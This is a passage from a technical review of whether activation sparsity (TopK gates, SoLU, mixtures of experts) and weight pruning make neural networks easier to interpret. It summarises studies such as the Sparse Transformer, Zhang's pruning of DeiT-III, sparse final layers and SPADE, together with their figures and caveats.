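A description of when a weight matters is also only part of an explanation. A reader who knows that a weight is important at `import` still doesn't know what it contributes to the prediction there. And because the method removes one weight at a time, it can miss weights that do the same job. Removing either one alone may have little effect on the model's performance, so both look unimportant.

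Examining single weights can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to speech verbs such as "whispered" has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six increase the neuron's activation at speech verbs, three reduce it at verbs of thinking such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. One reduces it at "would" and "could", but that description recovers only 27 per cent of the effect and fails the test. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

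## Masking neurons instead of weights

The weight masks described so far are the same for every token. A TopK gate masks activations instead. On each token, it keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. (A similar gate can act on the links between tokens in attention.)

The dense matrix $W$ from the first section has sixteen weights, all nonzero. For the input $(1,2,0,1)$, the four neurons output $(1,3,3.5,0)$ after a ReLU. A gate with K = 2 leaves $(0,3,3.5,0)$, so the mask is $(0,1,1,0)$. For the input $(2,0,0,1)$, the neurons output $(5,0,2,2.5)$ and the mask is $(1,0,0,1)$. Each input uses two neurons, but together the two inputs use all four neurons and all sixteen weights.

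The hope is that the gate discourages neurons from responding to unrelated concepts. In a dense layer, a neuron that fires for both French text and open brackets does little harm, because other neurons can cancel its unwanted effects. If only eight neurons are active, there are few others to cancel them.

### SoLU and the features it may hide

Anthropic tried a softer version of this idea in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

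$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Large activations suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as $(4,0,0,0)$, stays almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four, $(1,1,1,1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors putting each feature in its own neuron during training.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after it removed this loss in performance in models of up to about 50 billion parameters. The researchers looked at the texts on which randomly chosen neurons fired most strongly, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons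 from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. With 60 neurons sampled from each model, this is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

Elhage and colleagues warn that SoLU may hide some features instead of separating them. LayerNorm rescales the activations, so it enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk:

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
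|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the signal is 3.79 in one case and 0.37 in the other, and someone inspecting the activations might ignore the second. But the next layer receives 1.73 and 1, so a feature spread over several neurons can still affect the output while being almost invisible to the person interpreting the model.

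One of the researchers checked a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that after LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded. In a later note on the paper, the team said they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially in models designed to make those activations look clean.

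### The Sparse Transformer

A TopK gate sets activations to exactly zero, so no later step can enlarge the ones it removes. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built such a gate into every MLP layer of a small language model:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr).$$

The model has 5 layers and 256 residual channels, and it learned from 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each layer has $256M$ neurons, where $M$ is the width multiplier. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, with seven values of $M$ from 1 to 64 and K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. They chose the model with $M=32$ and K = 8 for closer study. In each of its layers, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons can be active on a token.

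To score a neuron, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. Using only the description, the model then sorts 20 new examples into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The neuron's score is the share the model gets right, and scores are averaged over 100 random neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
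| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from the gate rather than the added width. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 dense neurons adds 0.06 to the score, and adding the gate at that width adds another 0.20. This is a larger and cleaner difference than SoLU produced.

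The intervals reflect variation from sampling neurons but not from retraining the models, since all 35 used the same random seed and data order. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards and may fail to describe neurons that a better judge could explain. It judged the dense and sparse models in the same way, so their ranking is probably more reliable than their scores. The effect of using simple stories is harder to account for, because a model trained on them needs few abstract concepts, and those may be the hardest to represent with separate neurons.

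The test also favours strong activations, because it picks active examples in proportion to their strength. Korznikov and colleagues published separate displays for 20 random neurons that include weak activations. One neuron fires strongly at phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of its peak strength it still fires on "learned that". Another fires strongly at the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". At a tenth of its peak, it fires on the "that" in "she heard that" and the "It" in "It was foolish", which don't fit the description. The gate may encourage these weak, unrelated activations because it keeps eight neurons for every token, as long as at least eight are positive, even if only three are relevant to the text.

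### Small circuits for single predictions

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons that individual predictions depend on. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, the probability was still about 95 per cent of its original value. Removing those 11 neurons cut it to a fifth of its original value, while removing 11 random ones hardly changed it. One of the neurons seems to represent a character's hunger. Setting its activation to a large negative value lowered the probability of "eat" and "ate" and raised that of unrelated verbs such as "spin".

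They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons. Across all 16 prompts, the search reached 95 per cent of the full model's probability on 15, using a median of 12 neurons and a range of 3 to 49.

However, some of these circuits have the faults described in the previous section. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but when they are removed, "mirror" keeps 90 per cent of its original probability. Other neurons must be able to produce the same answer, so the three are at most part of the explanation. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", a circuit of 20 neurons gives "chase" a probability of about 91 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent in the full model. The search evidently left out neurons that lower the probability of "chase", just as the invented circuit with nodes A and B left out B.

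The experiment also didn't extract circuits from a dense model for comparison. This comparison matters because Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that control behaviour in ordinary dense models. Each circuit here explains only one prompt, whereas those of Gao and colleagues have to work on every example of a task. The neuron count also omits most of what someone has to read to understand a circuit. Each neuron in the Sparse Transformer has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights, while the 12-node circuit that closes strings in OpenAI's weight-sparse model has only 9 edges.

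### Compressing a sparse layer, and trying to recover it

Because the neurons of the Sparse Transformer are fairly easy to interpret, Korznikov and colleagues used them to study superposition in a model of real text. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer represented each sparse neuron mainly with about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron was mainly a combination of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have little in common.

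The superposition hypothesis predicts this result. But the dense layer was copying a sparse layer, so the result shows only that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them in this way.

They also tested whether separate networks could recover the sparse neurons from the layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder, trained only on the layer's output, found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true neurons' output vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, trained to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Both networks were given the correct number of neurons and the correct K, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. These results are a good reason to build the gate in during training when that is feasible.

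### The price in width

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final losses of their 35 models:

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}.$$

Lowering K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015}\approx1.032$, an increase of about 3 per cent. To make up for it, the layer has to become wider by a factor $r$ that satisfies $r^{0.038}=8^{0.015}$, so

$$r=8^{0.015/0.038}=8^{0.395}\approx2.3.$$

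Cutting the number of active neurons eightfold therefore requires slightly more than doubling the width. Within the 95 per cent intervals for the two exponents, the width could need to grow by a factor of about 1.9 to 3.

The factor of 2.3 applies only to a model that already has a gate. Compared with an ordinary dense model, the Sparse Transformer needs about eight times as many MLP weights to reach the same loss, 21 million instead of 2.6 million. The matching dense model has $M=4$ and is eight times narrower. The formula gives nearly the same answer if K for a dense layer counts all of its neurons. Going from 1,024 active neurons to 8 is a 128-fold cut, and $128^{0.395}$ is about 6.8.

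Small errors in the formula also correspond to large differences in width, because the loss depends only weakly on width. For the main model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441, but the actual loss was 1.466. According to the formula, closing that gap would take a layer 1.6 times as wide. Using these numbers to plan a model thousands of times larger would be risky.

The gate saves less computation than one might expect, because the network has to compute all 8,192 activations before it can select the eight largest. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer for each token, four times what the matching dense layer needs in total, even if the software skips every zero afterwards.

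Widening the layer further leaves more neurons dead. Every 1,000 steps, the training procedure gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired. Even so, 3.5 per cent were dead in the main model and 22.9 per cent in the model twice as wide with the same K. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, report much higher rates for sparse autoencoders trained on simple synthetic images. When they cut the number of active units from 500 to 50 out of 8,192, between 34 and 63 per cent of units died, depending on the images. They call this a collapse of interpretability.

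Roy and colleagues define "dead" much more broadly, though, as active on fewer than one example in a thousand. In the Sparse Transformer, even the average neuron is active on only one token in 1,024. The neuron for learning a lesson is active on about three in ten thousand, so it would count as dead, though it is one of the easiest to interpret. Unlike a unit that never fires, which wastes capacity, a unit that rarely fires may represent something rare.

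### Experts as groups of neurons

Mixture-of-experts models select which neurons to run before computing them. The neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small network called a router scores the experts so that the model runs only those with the highest scores. This amounts to a coarse mask. If 8,192 neurons are split into 64 equal experts and the router selects one, the mask turns on 128 neurons together and turns off the other 8,064. Nothing forces a neuron within the selected expert to specialise, and it may be as polysemantic as a neuron in a small dense layer.

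There is little evidence on whether experts make neurons easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues say the active units remain polysemantic, citing work by Guo and colleagues (2026). Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, cites a finding by Herbst and colleagues that expert neurons tend to become less polysemantic as a smaller share of the model is active. The two claims are compatible, since a neuron can mix fewer concepts and still mix several. Neither citation includes a figure for the size of the improvement.

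Schug reduces each expert to a single neuron, which makes the mask as fine as a TopK gate. To avoid scoring every neuron separately, the router produces two short lists of scores, and each neuron's score combines one number from each list. With a million neurons, each list needs only a thousand numbers. The model keeps the eight best neurons and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }8} g_i\,w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

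where $g_i$ is the router's score for neuron $i$. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) The neurons have no nonlinear function of their own, so once the router has chosen, the layer only multiplies and adds. Putting a ReLU back raised the perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design matched or beat dense layers and ordinary mixtures of experts that used the same amount of arithmetic. It therefore avoids much of the Sparse Transformer's inefficiency. However, Schug measured the amount of arithmetic rather than the time it took, and current chips are much better at dense multiplication.

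The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and examined the masks instead of the neurons. Schug recorded which neurons the router chose for each token, and how strongly, then compared these choices across many stories. Names had similar masks, as did forms of the verb "to be". The masks closest to that of "dog" included those of other animals, but the masks closest to that of "wore" belonged to tokens with no clear connection to it.

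Schug also tested whether changing the masks changes the model's predictions. For a prompt such as "The turtle was", he replaced the router's choices with those from a prompt about a different animal or object. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the adjective that usually goes with the other noun, and swapping at the noun had a stronger effect than swapping at "was". The masks therefore carry some of the information about the noun that the model uses to predict the adjective. But similar words also tend to have similar activations in dense models, and without a dense model for comparison it is hard to say how much easier the masks make the network to interpret.

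### Combining the two kinds of mask

A TopK gate and a weight mask reduce different parts of a reader's work. The table compares one MLP layer from each kind of model, assuming that the weight-sparse layer is four times as wide as its residual stream of 2,048 channels.

| | Neurons | Active on one token | Weights per neuron | Weights on active neurons, one token | Weights in the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
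| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | up to 1,024 | 512 | up to 524,000 | 524,000 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 512 | 4,100 | 4.2 million |
| Weight-sparse, one weight in 1,000 | 8,192 | 2,048 | about 4 | about 8,400 | about 34,000 |

For a single token, the two sparse layers leave a similar number of weights to examine. Over all possible text, the Sparse Transformer's layer leaves more than a hundred times as many weights as the weight-sparse layer, and eight times as many as the dense one. A TopK gate is therefore most useful for explaining particular predictions, while a weight mask is most useful for understanding everything a layer can do. The models learned from different data, so the table doesn't show which performs better.

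The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues already combine weight and activation sparsity. Mild activation sparsity helped these models, but strong activation sparsity harmed them. One possible reason is that a neuron with only four weights can compute very little alone, so a layer may need more active neurons than strong activation sparsity allows.

Sparse weights also make activations sparser, even without a gate. Values in the residual stream are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. If sixteen channels all hold 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the kurtosis is 1. If one channel holds 4 and the others hold 0, the average square is the same, but the kurtosis measured around zero is 16. Kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. Gao and colleagues also found that a model with sparse weights can keep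 more neurons active before they become polysemantic, so a weight mask partly replaces the gate.

They suggest that experts could do something similar for weights. If each token used only some of the experts, the model might be able to have more nonzero weights in total without packing several computations into the same weights. Gao and colleagues list weight-sparse mixtures of experts as future work, partly because they might take less compute to run.

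## Whether pruning a trained network makes it easier to interpret

Deleting weights from a trained network takes far less compute than training a sparse one from the start, and many networks can lose most of their weights this way with hardly any loss of accuracy. If pruning also made them easier to interpret, there would be much less reason to train sparse networks from the start. Pruning here means removing weights permanently, whereas the circuit searches described earlier only freeze nodes.

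### Concepts in a pruned image classifier

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three ways pruning might affect interpretability. It might make a network easier to interpret by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simple function. It might make the network harder to interpret by forcing it to compress its concepts into fewer weights. Or it might make no difference until the network starts losing accuracy.

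They pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 in rounds. In each round, they removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. To measure interpretability, they used network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit responds strongly with the regions a person has outlined as showing a concept, such as a colour, texture or object. The method divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, and counts the unit as interpretable if the result is above 0.05.

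After eight rounds of pruning, with 16.8 per cent of the weights left, the network was as accurate as before and had as many interpretable units. Further pruning reduced both. This happened in all three networks, and pruning never brought a clear improvement. Even with 89 per cent of the weights gone, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still detected the same concept.

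The threshold of 0.05 is generous, though. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and they share 150. The ratio is 150/2,850, or 0.053, so the unit passes although 85 per cent of the pixels it responds to lie outside the concept. Network dissection also doesn't measure the connections between units, which a weight mask simplifies more directly than anything else. The result is therefore good evidence that pruning doesn't give units cleaner meanings, but it doesn't show whether pruning makes the computation between them easier to follow.

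### Five levels of a vision transformer

Zhang examined whether pruning makes DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, easier to interpret. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights of every neuron. Zhang compared the dense and pruned models at five levels, because a network can become simpler at one level but not another.

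| Level | What Zhang measured |
|---|---|
| Weights | How cleanly the weights of each MLP layer split into groups |
| Neurons | How well a neuron separates one class from the rest, and how many classes it responds to |
| Sparse autoencoder features | The same two properties |
| Class circuits | How many nodes reproduce the model's decision about one class, and how many of them other classes share |
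| Saliency maps | Whether the pixels that a map marks as important really drive the prediction |

Pruned models usually need further training, called finetuning, to recover their accuracy. Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy of the model the same finetuning. The copy's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 81.6 per cent. After finetuning, the model with 70 per cent of its weights removed had an accuracy of 80.4 per cent, and the one with 90 per cent removed had 61.5 per cent.

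Finetuning made the most important neurons worse at separating classes, and pruning reversed a little of that drop. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of a class, these neurons scored 0.853 in the original model, 0.773 in the finetuned dense control and 0.791 in the 70 per cent pruned model. In DeiT-B, a related model, pruning lowered the score slightly instead. The pruned model's autoencoder features separated classes less well than the original's but responded to slightly fewer classes. Zhang warns that the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately, so these differences partly reflect how well each autoencoder fits.

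Only the weights became simpler on every measure. Zhang divided each MLP layer into 12 groups and added up the share of each group's connection weight that went to other groups. The modularity gap is how far this total falls below the total for shuffled copies of the same weights. The gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70 per cent sparsity and 1.03 at 90 per cent. Finetuning without pruning left it at 0.27.

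Even the largest gap, 1.03, is modest when spread over 12 groups. On average, the share of weight leaving a group is about 9 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy. Much of the increase also comes from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70 per cent sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

### Class circuits at matched fidelity

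To test whether the model's decisions also became simpler, Zhang used a learned mask to search for circuits, much as Gao and colleagues did. A class circuit has to match the full model on whether to choose a particular class, such as "American alligator", over all others. The model has 74,160 nodes, and the search fixes each node outside the circuit at its average value.

Zhang made two changes in response to problems like those Drori found. First, the circuit has to match the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Second, when the circuit normalises its activations, it divides by a number at least as large as the full model would use, so that the activations of a few remaining nodes can't grow to compensate for the missing ones.

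The circuits also have to be equally faithful, because a circuit can always become smaller by matching its model less closely. Simply counting the images on which circuit and model agree is misleading when a model rarely chooses the class. Zhang instead used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p-e}{1-e},$$

where $p$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model chooses "alligator" for 45 of 100 images, its circuit does so equally often, and they agree on 90 images. Chance agreement is $0.45^2+0.55^2=0.505$, so $\kappa=0.80$. If a heavily pruned model and its circuit each choose "alligator" only 20 times, chance agreement is 0.68, and the same 90 agreements give $\kappa=0.69$. A circuit that never chose "alligator" would agree with this second model on 80 images, but its kappa would be zero.

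For each class, Zhang found the lowest kappa among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their kappa matched it. The dense model's alligator circuit, for example, had a kappa of 0.72, while the lowest was 0.68. Trimming the circuit to match reduced it from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of the nodes.

Averaged over 100 classes, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes, or about 11,100. The circuits of the four Wanda-pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison with the finetuned dense model, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70 per cent sparsity added another 0.58. Removing the smallest weights regardless of their inputs enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. Pruning also didn't make the circuits for different classes more distinct. The nodes common to at least 90 per cent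 of the circuits made up about the same share of a circuit at 70 per cent sparsity, and a slightly larger share at 90 per cent sparsity.

The increase may come partly from freezing removed nodes at their averages. Pruned models lose more accuracy than dense ones when random nodes are frozen this way, so their circuits may need extra nodes just to withstand the freezing. Zhang checked this on 20 classes by instead giving each removed node its activation from an image of another class. The 70 per cent pruned model still needed 1.09 points more nodes than the dense one. For the 90 per cent pruned model, the difference was 0.18 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.07 to 1.25, so no clear difference remained. Both pruned models had recovered from pruning by learning to imitate the dense model's outputs instead of training on labels. The safest conclusion is that pruning doesn't shrink class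 circuits. Whether it enlarges them at high sparsity depends on how nodes are removed.

A circuit of 11,000 nodes is also far too large for a person to read. Zhang notes that trimming exaggerates the absolute sizes, but even the best of three search settings kept 9.2 per cent of the dense model's nodes, or about 6,800. None of these models had a circuit nearly as small as the string-closing circuit, which has a dozen nodes.

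### Restoring the deleted weights

A mask search can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use, so Zhang tested whether the class circuits contain what the model depends on. Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70 per cent sparsity without finetuning, which left an average accuracy of 70 per cent on the 100 classes. For one class at a time, Zhang then restored deleted weights that had both ends in that class's dense circuit. This raised the average accuracy on the restored class to 84 per cent. The restored weights were only about 3.6 per cent of all the weights in the model's layers.

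Restoring the same number of weights outside the circuit did much less. In the strictest version of the test, the comparison weights came from the same layers as the circuit's and had similar pruning scores. Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94 per cent of the damage, measured by the log probability the model gave the right class, while restoring the comparison weights undid 8 per cent. The circuit's weights did better in all 100 classes. Restoring weights chosen by their Wanda scores on images of the class, without using a circuit, undid 65 per cent.

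These results make it unlikely that the circuits are artifacts of the searches. They don't show that every node is necessary, because a circuit with 15 per cent of the nodes could include many that contribute little.

### Counting edges or counting nodes

Zhang's pruned circuits are much simpler by weight count, with about a third as many weights as the dense circuits at 70 per cent sparsity and about a ninth as many at 90 per cent. But pruning would produce nearly the same reduction even if it had no effect on how the model makes decisions.

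Take a circuit in which ten nodes each read from ten others. In a dense network it has 20 nodes and 100 edges. Deleting 70 per cent of the network's weights at random leaves about 30 of those edges, a 3.3-fold reduction, but all 20 nodes are still there to interpret. In general, if a share $s$ of the weights survives and the circuit keeps its nodes, the number of edges falls by a factor of $1/s$. To find out whether the circuit itself has changed, one can divide by this expected reduction:

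$$r=\frac{E_{\text{pruned}}}{s\,E_{\text{dense}}},$$

where $E$ is the number of edges in the circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit shrank only because the whole network did, and a value below 1 means that it shrank by more.

An earlier version of Zhang's study, which used a less careful search, shows how much the two counts can differ. At 70 per cent sparsity, the circuits had 12.9 per cent of the original model's edges, compared with 32.4 per cent for the dense model's circuits. That is 2.5 times fewer, but the circuits took up a larger share of the edges left after pruning ($r$ = 1.33). They also used 41.6 per cent of the nodes, up from 29.0 per cent. The current version's corrected search cuts the difference in nodes from more than 12 percentage points to less than one and lowers $r$ to between 1.04 and 1.09.

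The same arithmetic applies to the finding that circuits in weight-sparse language models have 16 times fewer edges than those in dense models. If the sparse model keeps one weight in a thousand at random positions, a circuit with two layers of $n$ nodes each has $n^2$ edges in the dense model and $n^2/1000$ in the sparse one. The sparse circuit could then have nearly eight times as many nodes per layer and still have 16 times fewer edges, because $7.9^2/1000$ is about 1/16. Real sparse circuits aren't random, and some are small by either count, such as the string circuit with its 12 nodes and 9 edges. But fewer edges alone don't mean there is less to interpret, so a study should also report the number of nodes.

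Having fewer edges makes a small circuit easier to trace, but it helps only slightly when the circuit still has millions of weights, as Zhang's pruned circuits do.

### Why training sparse from the start may differ

Zhang's results don't contradict the evidence from weight-sparse language models, because the two kinds of network differ in several ways, including how sparse they are. A neuron in DeiT-III's MLP layers has 768 inputs. Pruning leaves about 230 of them at 70 per cent sparsity and 77 at 90 per cent, so the neuron can still combine many concepts. In the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' models, a neuron has about four weights in total. Pruning DeiT-III that far would probably ruin it, since removing 90 per cent of the weights already lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points.

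The networks also had different amounts of freedom to reorganise. Zhang finetuned the pruned models for two passes through the data, with a low learning rate and a fixed mask. Gao and colleagues' networks could change their masks throughout training, and were wide enough to use separate neurons for separate behaviours. Frankle and Bau gave their networks more freedom than Zhang did, by retraining them almost from the start after every round of pruning. They suggested that this might help a network learn cleaner concepts, but the number of interpretable units didn't rise. At moderate sparsity, more retraining therefore seems insufficient to make a network easier to interpret, at least at the level of single units.

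The tasks also differ, which could explain some of the difference in circuit size. Choosing between two quotation marks may need only a few facts about the text, while telling an alligator from 999 other classes may need many shapes and textures. Still, Zhang's study shows that a network with sparse or modular weights does not necessarily make decisions in a simple way.

### A sparse final layer

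Pruning has been more useful when researchers applied it to a small part of a network. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the body of the network alone and replaced only its final layer. In ResNet-50 this layer gives each class a score by adding up 2,048 features, each multiplied by a coefficient. They fitted new coefficients $\beta$ with a penalty called the elastic net:

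$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2+\alpha\sum_i|\beta_i|\right).$$

The absolute-value term in the penalty can make coefficients exactly zero. In the simplest case, with one feature and $\alpha=1$, a coefficient that would be 2 without the penalty becomes 1.5 when $\lambda=0.5$, and one that would be 0.3 becomes zero. Increasing $\lambda$ step by step gives a series of layers from dense to empty. Wong and colleagues used the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

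On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. The cost was higher on photographs of ten kinds of place, where it fell from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent. To see whether the most heavily weighted features really explain the decisions, Wong and colleagues kept only those, then removed only those:

| Final layer | Accuracy with all features | With only the top features | With only the rest |
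|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment of a sentence, dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of a sentence, sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

The top features are the ten with the largest coefficients for each ImageNet class and the five with the largest coefficients for sentiment. The dense sentiment model did equally well without its top five, so studying them would reveal almost nothing about its decisions. The sparse model's top five accounted for all of its decisions.

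Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the sparse layer. Paid annotators saw pictures representing five features that the layer used for a class, together with their coefficients, but weren't told the class. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent for the dense one, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The sparse layer has a practical advantage because five features reveal more of a decision based on 20 or 30 features than of one based on 2,048.

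The short list also exposed a fault in Debiased-BERT, a language model trained to classify toxic comments without treating references to identity groups as signs of toxicity. Its sparse layer showed that the model instead treated these references as evidence against toxicity. When the word "christianity" was added to toxic comments, the sparse version classified them as harmless 74.4 per cent of the time. The original model, with its dense layer, made the same mistake 62.2 per cent of the time, so the fault was present before the layer was made sparse.

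This success is strong evidence that sparsity aids interpretation where each connection has a simple role, as in the final layer, where a coefficient adds to or subtracts from a class's score. But the features come from dozens of unchanged dense layers. A reader can see that a feature counts towards "quill" without knowing how the network computes that feature or whether it also responds to something else.

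### Pruning separately for each input

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, prune the whole network but make a new mask for every picture. They first create a batch of slightly altered copies of the picture, with different crops, colours and hidden patches. For each layer, they then look for a sparse weight matrix $\tilde W$ that gives nearly the same outputs as the original $W$ on that batch:

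$$\min_{\tilde W}\;\lVert\tilde W X-WX\rVert^2,$$

with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. The columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs for the altered copies. Suppose a neuron has the weights 1 and 2, and its inputs for this picture are 3 and 0.1. Removing the first weight changes the output by 3, while removing the second changes it by only 0.2, so the second can go although it is larger. For a picture in which the second input is strong, the opposite may be true.

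SPADE prunes a copy of the network to explain a single prediction, in the hope of removing the connections that make a neuron respond to concepts absent from the picture. The original network still makes the predictions. For example, ResNet-50 wrongly classified one picture of a matchstick and another of a spotlight as lighters. The usual method, generating an image that strongly activates the "lighter" neuron, gave no useful clue as to why. Applied to the pruned copies, the same method produced a match head for one picture and a flame for the other.

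To test saliency maps against a known answer, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used a network trained to misclassify any picture containing a certain emoji. A good map should mark the emoji. Ten mapping methods averaged 91.0 per cent on the dense network and 96.6 per cent after pruning with SPADE, where 100 per cent means that every emoji pixel ranks above all others. They averaged 91.5 per cent with Wong and colleagues' sparse final layer, but that layer was not designed to locate pixels.

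On ordinary pictures the improvement was smaller and less consistent. One test adds pixels to a blank image in the map's order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. With a faster version of SPADE, the average score rose from 44.2 to 47.2 per cent, but the score for LIME, previously the highest-scoring mapping method, fell from 73.2 to 65.4 per cent.

In a study with 24 volunteers, people saw an image representing a class neuron and had to choose which of two regions in a photograph activated it. They chose correctly 69.8 per cent of the time with SPADE and 56.7 per cent without it. Part of the gain came from people answering more often, as "undecided" responses fell from 22.9 to 12.6 per cent. When people did choose, they were correct 79.9 per cent of the time with SPADE and 73.6 per cent without. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a saliency method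 applied to the dense network, and that method may itself be wrong.

The most accurate version takes about 16 minutes per picture, and the fastest about 3 seconds. Like a TopK gate, a mask made for one picture helps explain a single decision but not the model's general behaviour. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also say they need more evidence for their idea that the method works by separating the concepts mixed in a neuron.

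### Later studies, and what a fair comparison needs

More recent work on pruning whole image classifiers gives mixed results. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that the right amount of pruning could make the attention of ResNet-18, a small classifier, more like a person's. Heavy pruning merged unrelated visual patterns into one concept even while accuracy held up. Frankle and Bau, by contrast, saw no loss of concepts until accuracy fell. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) reports that the effect depends on the architecture. In convolutional networks such as ResNet, higher interpretability went with lower accuracy, while in vision transformers interpretability and accuracy tended to fall together.

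Results based on saliency maps need a control for how easily the model loses confidence when any pixels are deleted. One common test deletes pixels in the map's order of importance and averages the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score should mean a better map. Zhang's scores were 0.216 for the dense model, 0.210 for the finetuned dense model and 0.180 for the model pruned to 70 per cent. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.394, 0.385 and 0.317, so the pruned model loses confidence faster whichever pixels are deleted. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.178 in the dense model to 0.137 in the pruned one.

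Circuit comparisons are at least as sensitive to method. One model was pruned to 90 per cent and trained to imitate the dense model. The table shows how much larger or smaller its circuits appeared than the dense model's under different choices of method. Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the rows use different sets of classes.

| Choice in the search | Weaker version | Difference from dense, in points of nodes | Zhang's version | Difference from dense |
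|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | Sorted by class | +6.1 | Shuffled | +1.5 |
| Normalisation | May amplify remaining nodes | −2.3 | No amplification | +0.3 |
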